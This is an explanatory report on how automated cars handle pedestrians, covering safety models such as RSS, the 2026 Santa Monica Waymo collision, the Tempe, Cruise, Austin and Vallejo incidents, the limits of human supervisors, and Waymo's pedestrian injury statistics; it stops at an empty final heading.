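This model is simplified. The car does not swerve, and a pedestrian who arrives after the front of the car has passed could still run into its side. A roof-mounted sensor may also detect an adult's head above a low car before the rest of the body appears, though it won't detect a small child behind an SUV.

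Even so, the table shows that moving from one metre to two metres away from a walking pedestrian raises the car's limit from 7.5 to 33 mph, so a car with room to spare should often move over as well as slow down. But on a narrow street, a car slow enough to rule out hitting a child who runs out at the worst moment would be too slow to be useful.

The car can still limit the harm by driving slowly. According to Hussain and colleagues' curve, a pedestrian hit by a car that doesn't brake has roughly a 3 percent risk of dying at 15 mph, 13 percent at 25 mph and more than 60 percent at 40 mph. A lower speed protects people even when the car's sensors and software fail to respond to them, which faster reactions cannot do.

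### Reasonable assumptions and blame

The last two columns differ only because they assume different speeds for a hidden person, and somebody has to choose that speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed a way to make such choices explicit. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules of the road into formulas. It requires the car to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid a collision whenever it can do so without causing another, even if somebody else would be to blame.

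RSS builds its safe distances from cautious assumptions about the car itself. For a stationary obstacle ahead, the distance is

v × ρ + ½ × α × ρ² + (v + α × ρ)² / (2b)

Here ρ is the car's response time, α is its maximum possible acceleration before it responds, and b is the minimum braking it commits to, which can be well below the most its tyres allow. At 25 mph, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 4, the distance is about 24 metres. The simpler formula with hard braking gave 13.5 metres, so defensible inputs can nearly double the distance that a "safe" car has to leave.

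Assumptions about other people limit what the car has to guard against. An RSS car has to allow for a pedestrian who might appear from a hidden area, but only one moving no faster than a speed somebody has set as reasonable. Without such a limit the car could hardly move, since a fast enough runner could always reach its path before it stopped. The later engineering standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should cover but does not set their values.

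Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guarantee that a car which follows the rules of RSS will not cause a collision, and that if everybody followed them there would be none. They don't claim that RSS prevents all collisions, and point out that a car hemmed in by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

A car can satisfy Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and still kill a pedestrian who doesn't follow the rules. Suppose a developer assumes that pedestrians move no faster than a walk. A car passes parked vehicles at 20 mph, leaving a gap of a metre and a half, and hits a nine-year-old who runs out. Under RSS the car is not at fault, because she was moving faster than the developer assumed. But children run into roads often enough that any driver should expect it. The "safe system" approach therefore aims for speeds and street designs that let people survive such mistakes.

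A developer could answer part of the objection by choosing different numbers, assuming running children near schools and walking adults elsewhere. RSS makes this easier because a regulator can read the assumption and demand a different one, which is harder with a neural network that learned caution from recorded driving. But blame doesn't measure harm, whatever numbers the developer chooses. If a company's cars hit ten children a year and every child was at fault, the company would have a good legal defence, but its cars would still have a serious safety problem. A regulator should therefore count injuries in collisions where the car wasn't to blame, as well as the collisions the car caused.

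### Planning for the worst or for the likely

Worst-case planning requires the car to be safe against everything its assumptions allow, however unlikely. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) presents a method that treats hidden areas as possibly occupied, calculates everywhere unseen traffic could reach, and lets the car take a path only if it remains safe in all those cases. The method doesn't need an estimate of how often anybody emerges from hidden areas, which is a strength because such estimates are poor. However, it tends to produce slow cars, and in a crowd it leads to the freezing robot problem.

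The added travel time depends on where the car slows down. A three-mile trip takes just over 7 minutes at a steady 25 mph, 12 minutes at 15 mph and 24 minutes at the 7.5 mph that the table gives for a one-metre gap. Few people would pay for a ride that slow, and other drivers would overtake, perhaps dangerously. But slowing from 25 to 15 mph for a single 100-metre block outside a school adds only six seconds.

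Probabilistic planning multiplies the chance of an event by the harm it would do, and weighs the result against the time needed to avoid it. Suppose that passing a parked van at 15 mph instead of 25 takes 1.2 seconds longer, and that if somebody steps out at the wrong moment, the higher speed adds 10 percentage points to their risk of death. If a death takes away 40 years of life, or about 1.3 billion seconds, the car should slow down when the chance of somebody stepping out at that moment is greater than about one in 100 million.

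Nobody knows that chance for a particular van to anything like the required accuracy. It is surely far higher outside a school at 8:30 a.m. than on the same street at 3 a.m. A planner that learned one average rate for all parked vans would be too slow at night and too fast at drop-off time, while one that took the difference into account would slow down where it helps most. The passenger also gains the time while the pedestrian bears the risk, but the sum treats the passenger's seconds and the pedestrian's years as if they belonged to the same person. This is a reason to give the pedestrian's side more weight than the arithmetic does.

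The two methods work well together. A worst-case rule, using assumptions that suit the place and time of day, can set a limit that the car never exceeds. Probabilities can guide the car's choices below that limit, and the limit protects people if the probabilities are wrong.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. the car, a Jaguar I-Pace, dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the intersection where the Waymo had just turned.

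The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on its kerb side, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Suburban, a very tall SUV, stood between her and the approaching Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not need an ambulance. She had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the police account in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

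The NTSB has not published an impact speed, and the only figures come from Waymo. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company says its car hit the girl at under 6 mph. It says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and that the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit. Wessling (2026) pointed out in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video.

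In a simple calculation, the claimed difference between 6 and 14 mph amounts to braking about a quarter of a second later. At 0.8 g, a car covers 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. If both reach the girl at the same point on the road, the human must have started braking 2.0 metres later, a distance a car covers in 0.27 seconds at 17 mph. The delay would be 0.36 seconds with gentler braking of 0.6 g, and 0.21 seconds at 1 g.

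Waymo's hypothetical human driver is a demanding comparison because that driver reacts so quickly. If the car took half a second to react, that driver took less than 0.8 seconds. A surprised driver, who needs 1.5 seconds to react according to the stopping-distance table, would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. If Waymo's figure for the impact speed is right, the car's quick braking probably meant it hit her less hard than most drivers would have in the same position.

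The same numbers show how little extra caution could have prevented the collision. Leaving reaction time aside, a car stops within those 3.2 metres if its approach speed is no more than

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

That is 1.1 mph slower than the Waymo was going, and the result is the same for any constant deceleration. Including half a second of reaction time lowers the required reduction in speed to 0.7 mph, because a slower car also covers less ground before it brakes. The reduction would be smaller still if the true impact speed was below 6 mph. The Waymo might therefore have avoided contact if it had approached about 1 mph slower.

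This conclusion depends on the car braking steadily in a straight line and the girl coming into view at the same distance as she did on the day. A car that had driven more slowly since the turn would, if anything, have been further away when she appeared.

Whether the car hit her also depended on her own movement. The queue was on the car's left and the damage was near its right headlight, so she had apparently crossed nearly the full width of the car when it reached her. If she was running at 3 metres per second, a slightly slower car might have arrived after she had passed. A human driver who braked 0.27 seconds later than the Waymo would have reached the spot about 0.2 seconds before it did. She would then have been about 60 centimetres further back but still in front of the car, which is consistent with Waymo's claim that the human would have hit her. If she had frozen in the road instead,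 a car could have avoided her only by stopping or swerving.

A driver with slower reactions could also have avoided the collision by approaching more slowly. Waymo's imaginary driver, who brakes 0.27 seconds later than the car, would have stopped in time from an approach speed of 12 to 14 mph, depending on how quickly the car itself reacted. The car hit the girl in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. If it had stayed at 15 mph for those 40 feet, it would have stopped roughly half a metre short of her.

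Waymo's comparison doesn't cover any of this. Its published model of an attentive driver uses the car's own speed and position up to the moment of danger, so it can test only what happens afterwards. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off beforehand, or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a model that can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk. Running that model on this collision, from the left turn onwards, would test Koopman's argument much better.

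This doesn't prove that the car was careless. It was driving 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers would have gone faster. It's also easy to say after the event, when the place and moment are known, that the car should have gone 1 mph slower. But the car had just dropped somebody off at the school, and it was passing a line of stopped vehicles at the start of the school day. A planner that treated a running child as a reasonable possibility there would have driven more slowly, and the car was empty, so this would not have delayed a passenger. A researcher could check whether 17 mph was cautious by local standards by spending a few mornings measuring the speeds of human drivers on that block at drop-off time.

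Both federal investigations still appear to be open. In its account of 3 March 2026, the NTSB gives no probable cause and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation and that the account's details may change. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, but it can't compel Waymo to follow them.

NHTSA, which can order a recall, opened its own preliminary evaluation on 28 January. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. According to the document, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are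 still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a separate inquiry on 9 November.

NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and their speed limits, and how they detect children and groups of children. It also requested video overlaid with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Those records could show whether the software was already allowing for a child to step out from the queue before it detected one. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

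## What went wrong when automated cars met people on foot, and did human supervisors help?

The car that hit the girl in Santa Monica was empty, and many people would feel safer if a human supervised such cars. The supervisor could be a test operator paid to sit at the wheel, a private driver using driver assistance, or a company's remote assistant, who answers a driverless car's questions or suggests a path without driving it. A supervisor was available in each of the four events below, but none prevented what happened.

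The evidence is much better for some of these events than others. The NTSB has finished investigating only the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. The account of the 2023 crash in San Francisco comes mostly from reports that the robotaxi company commissioned. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the Austin case as ongoing in April 2026, and the only source for Vallejo is a preliminary police statement.

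### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber was testing an automated driving system in the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

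| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
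| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. The software failed because it predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, each reclassification left her with no history of movement. The software assumed that unknown objects stayed still and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lanes. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking her movement while continuously classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

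Uber had also restricted the car's braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, or a very sudden increase in braking, the software waited one second before braking. Uber's engineers wanted to prevent violent stops for hazards that didn't exist. The wait was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, the car braked hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

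The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph, when the software recognised the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken a quarter of a second to work, the car would still have slowed to about 17 mph by the time it reached her. On the curve that Hussain and colleagues estimated, that would have cut her risk of death from about 60 percent to about 4 percent.

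The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off in automated mode because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent British laboratory reported broadly similar results from track tests with a dummy.

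That left the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This estimate looks slightly low, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. If the time is counted from the end of the curve before the crash site, the stopping-distance formula gives about 2.7 seconds rather than the NTSB's 1.9.

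The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Uber therefore relied mainly on one operator's attention for protection in an emergency, but did little to make sure she was watching the road.

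### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The robotaxi and a Nissan were side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman started to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi's software correctly predicted that she would clear its lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to take care around anyone in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in the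 Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the braking command about half a second after she entered. A human driver could not be expected to react so fast, but could have started braking earlier, because the Nissan hit her in plain view of the robotaxi. At the robotaxi's speed, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to that first collision and then braked hard on a dry road would have stopped about seven metres short of her. The software had predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the woman would cross, but it did not allow for a collision between them, or for the possibility that a collision in the next lane could endanger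 someone in the robotaxi's lane.

The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then set off again a twentieth of a second later to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own location. It classified the crash as a side impact and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped because it detected that its wheels were slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

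Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened, though apparently with a slight delay. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, so they had perhaps four seconds to understand the situation and act. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did. The remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team worked it out only about six hours later.

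Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. In January 2024 it filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody there mentioned the dragging aloud. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose everything, but the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors and no regulators. Regulators rely on companies for much of their evidence about a car's behaviour, so an incomplete account can lead them to trust a system more than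 they should.

### Austin, 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait.

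After stopping, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered and one behind the Waymo.

The NTSB has not said why the agent got it wrong. Three of the other vehicles used the lane between the Waymo and the bus, so they might have briefly blocked the view, or the agent might have misread a clear picture. Either way, Waymo's system let one wrong answer release a car that had correctly stopped. If an agent wrongly says that a bus is active, the car loses a minute, but if the agent wrongly says that it isn't, the car may drive towards a child crossing the road. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence to let the car move than to keep it waiting.

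Human drivers broke this rule too, some of them in front of a car that had stopped. That doesn't excuse the Waymo, because a child in the road needs every vehicle to stop. A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling its cars to correct their behaviour around school buses.

### Vallejo, 2026

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California, and he died at the scene. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* reports that the driver told the California Highway Patrol the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so the crash is weak evidence about robotaxis.

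The CHP's preliminary review of the dashcam video found that the car was going about 70 mph when the man walked out from the right shoulder. Someone or something braked and steered left, but the car's right front hit him. At least one more vehicle then appears to have hit him as he lay in the road.

Caution is warranted because the CHP has not said whether the driver or the software braked and steered, and only the driver has said that the system was on. In another fatal crash, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla's driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The Vallejo car's data logs should show what happened.

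They might also show whether anybody could have avoided the man. At 70 mph, a car that reacts in half a second needs 78 metres to stop on a dry road. CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* puts the Tesla in the second lane from the left, so the man probably crossed at least one lane before he reached the car's lane. Walking across a lane takes about 2.6 seconds, and the car would have covered about 80 metres in that time. A system that detected him as he entered the neighbouring lane might just have stopped in time, but an attentive human would not have, because they need 109 metres. It's not known from how far away he was visible in the dark.

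Nine days earlier a Tesla had driven through a closed section of the same freeway in nearby Fairfield and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

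Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. To study the monotonous work of radar operators, Norman Mackworth had volunteers in 1948 watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent after the first half hour.

Automation makes the problem worse because it gives people good reason to relax. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers carried out two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They caught about four in five of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about one in three when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when monitoring was their only task, so workload mattered too. The NTSB cited this research in its Tempe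 report and concluded that better automation makes a supervisor more likely to miss a failure.

A human backup adds much less safety if the supervisor often misses the car's failures. Suppose an automated car mishandles one dangerous encounter in 10,000. If its supervisor misses one in 100 of those failures, the two together fail once in a million encounters. But if the supervisor misses two in three, as the volunteers did when the automation's reliability was constant, they fail once in 15,000, only a third less often than the car alone. The experiment used a laboratory task, so its miss rate may not apply to driving, but the benefit of a backup depends on how well the supervisor catches failures after thousands of uneventful miles.

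Keeping a supervisor's eyes on the road helps, but it doesn't ensure that they will intervene in time. In an experiment published in 2018 by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly on a test track for about half an hour, then failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of them, or 28 percent, crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, so a camera that checks a driver's gaze would not have caught the problem. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

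Experiments on fading vigilance cannot fully explain the Tempe operator's inattention, because she started the show before she set off. However, she had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times, which may have convinced her that looking away was safe.

### How long it takes to take over

Even an alert supervisor needs time to take control. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent.

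In the 2.7 seconds before the driver starts to avoid a collision, a car travels about 30 metres at 25 mph and about 85 metres at 70 mph. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, a car at 25 mph reaches the child in just over a second, so a supervisor who waited for an alert would act too late to help.

Most of these studies also timed only the driver's first response, such as touching the wheel or the brake, but it takes longer to drive well again. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. In another, by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no urgency. Designers who plan for the average driver will therefore give many people too little time.

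A supervisor who watches the road can respond before the car gives an alert, as a good test operator should, but has to decide whether the car is about to respond by itself. An operator who takes over at every pedestrian would learn little about the system, while one who waits to see whether the car brakes may run out of time to stop. In Tempe, the car was designed to leave the emergency to the operator during the one-second pause, but the alert came only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help even an operator who had been watching the road.

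### What remote assistants can do

Remote assistants have less time still. Suppose video takes a quarter of a second to reach an assistant and a command takes as long to return. If the assistant takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 25 mph travels about 22 metres before it responds, compared with less than six metres if a machine reacts in half a second. This calculation also assumes that someone is already watching. Robotaxi companies generally connect an assistant when the car requests help or something has gone wrong, and that person first has to work out what is happening.

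Remote assistance therefore can't protect someone who steps out suddenly. It is much more useful once the car has stopped, because a few seconds' delay then does little harm. In Santa Monica, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the Waymo to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). An assistant can also send help, talk to people at the scene through the car, or suggest a route around a blocked road.

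For the same reason, Koopman recommends that a car that has hit something wait for remote help before it moves. In San Francisco, this might well have prevented the car from dragging the woman, since it would have stayed where it was while the assistants looked at the video. Waiting might block traffic for a few minutes, however. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to clear the road quickly because they had drawn intense criticism for blocking streets.

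But the Austin case shows that an assistant with extra time can still answer wrongly. The assistant saw the scene only through the car's cameras and had to answer a narrow question. If assistants answered such questions correctly 99 percent of the time, they would still wrongly release 10 of every 1,000 cars that stopped for an active bus. Asking a second assistant would greatly reduce these errors if the two made mistakes independently, but would help much less if both saw the same obstructed picture.

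### What trained operators have achieved

The strongest evidence for supervision comes from professional test operators. In a 2020 paper, Waymo's safety researchers examined 6.1 million miles driven in automated mode with trained operators, plus 65,000 driverless miles. They counted 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. They also simulated what would have happened if operators had not taken over, and found 29 more contacts that would probably have occurred. The 29 come from Waymo's own simulations, and most contacts of either kind were minor, but the result is still good evidence that trained people catch many of an immature system's mistakes.

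Uber's record before the Tempe crash is also some evidence that supervision helped. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was not designed to account for. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, but its cars didn't hit a pedestrian in any of them. The software could sometimes predict a crossing from a person's movement, so operators don't deserve all the credit, but they probably prevented some collisions.

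Operators can also do better when their employer supports them. After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The NTSB welcomed these changes. But Uber also cut its testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which would make it hard to tell how much the new supervision helped.

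Koopman thinks Cruise removed its on-board operators too early. He argues that somebody in the car could have slowed down when the woman was trapped between lanes of traffic, and would very probably have kept it from driving on after the impact. Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate. This is a persuasive argument for keeping operators in cars while a system is immature, because a person on board notices a bump and a scream immediately, without having to connect by video.

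Good results from test operators are weak evidence of how safely private drivers will supervise driver assistance. A test operator is trained and paid to watch, works limited hours and, in a well-run company, has somebody checking on them. A private driver may be tired, may have bought the system in order to relax, and has no second person in the car whose job is to watch.

### What the four cases share

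In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, the car had useful information about the danger but failed to use it. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Cruise's software tracked the woman until after the Nissan hit her, then lost track of her and drove on with her underneath the car. The Waymo stopped for the bus, but moved off because of a wrong answer. More than better sensors, each car needed a rule that made it harder to dismiss evidence of a person in danger, such as keeping an object's history when its classification changes, or staying put after a collision until somebody has checked for a person underneath. Uber adopted the first of these rules after the crash, and in the company's own simulation, the updated software started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

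It's too early to say whether Vallejo fits this pattern, because nobody has published the Tesla's logs. Speed may matter more there than any software error, since even with a prompt reaction, a car has little chance of stopping in time from 70 mph.

The supervisors failed for different reasons. The Tempe operator wasn't looking, Cruise's remote staff connected too late, and Waymo's agent had time but gave the wrong answer. More training might have helped Waymo's agent, but it could not have given Cruise's staff more time. It is unclear whether the driver in Vallejo did everything possible or nothing at all.

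Herzberg, the woman in San Francisco and the man in Vallejo crossed where or when they were not supposed to, but the children in Austin were boarding their bus as they should. The San Francisco case was the only one in which the car added to somebody's injuries after it had stopped, and the only one in which investigators found that the company had left regulators with an incomplete account.

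## What does the crash record of driverless cars show about pedestrians?

Individual cases show how automated cars fail around pedestrians, but not how often. To work that out, researchers need the number of crashes, the distance the cars drove, and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough data for a detailed estimate.

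On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven on public roads with no human driver in the car, through June 2026. Over that distance its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one every 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 93, or one every 2.9 million miles, which makes its cars' rate 93 percent lower.

The seven include injuries of any severity, regardless of who was at fault in the crash. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of them. The miles come from Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Dallas is not included, so the data don't cover an August 2026 crash there that involved a Waymo and killed a pedestrian. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault. Waymo says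 it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths.

### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would do

The seven crashes come from reports that Waymo must file under a 2021 federal order from NHTSA. The figure of 93 is an estimate, known as a human benchmark, and Waymo's researchers make several choices to reach it.

The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, because the comparison is limited to surface streets. Few people walk on freeways, so including them would add many miles to the human record but hardly any pedestrian injuries. If freeways carried 40 percent of a county's traffic, including them would lower the pedestrian benchmark by nearly 40 percent and make Waymo look worse than it is.

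The researchers then weight the human figures by where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 0.6 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and a fifth of the county's traffic is downtown. The county average is 0.2, but if a robotaxi fleet drives 60 percent of its miles downtown, the right benchmark for it is 0.4.

The weighting can't account for the time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles at those hours than other traffic does, and too high if they drive a smaller share.

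Finally, the researchers add crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes instead of 93. The 32 percent is a national average for injury crashes of all kinds. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary between cities, and it may also differ for pedestrians.

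The rules about which crashes to count can also affect the comparison with human drivers. Waymo compares the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. This makes little difference for pedestrians, since most pedestrian crashes involve only one vehicle. Like the human data, Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the vehicle and those in which it was legally parked.

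Waymo's page lists "secondary crashes" separately, with 23 injury crashes against 55 expected. A case like the one in San Francisco in 2023, where another car threw a woman into a robotaxi's path, might be counted there instead of among the pedestrian crashes. Even a few such cases would noticeably change the pedestrian count of seven.

### How certain is a count of seven?

Chance alone could have made the count higher or lower. If the crashes are independent, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95 percent confidence interval for a count of seven runs from 2.8 to 14.4. If Waymo's cars really averaged 14.4 such crashes over this distance, they would have only a 2.5 percent chance of having seven or fewer, and if they averaged 2.8, they would have the same chance of having seven or more. Compared with the 93 expected crashes, the interval means a reduction of about 84 to 97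 percent.

This calculation treats the 93 as exact, which it isn't. The table shows how the result changes with a lower benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's estimate | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% | 77–96% |
| Waymo's estimate halved | 46.5 | 85% | 69–94% |
| Without the correction, then halved | 31.5 | 78% | 54–91% |

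Seven crashes would match human driving only if the benchmark were 13 times too high. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true average is 14.4 crashes, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high. It's hard to see how the choices described above could produce an error that large. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do on the same streets.

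The estimate has also been stable. In the page's March 2026 edition, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or 62 fewer, which implies about five crashes where 67 were expected. The June figures therefore added about two crashes, where human drivers would have had about 26.

Those recent miles are important because a cumulative record mixes old software with new. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* raises the question of whether the cars' more assertive driving style sacrifices caution for efficiency. The pedestrian figures show no sign of this so far, but two new crashes are too few to rule out a doubling of the injury rate.

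### What other studies found

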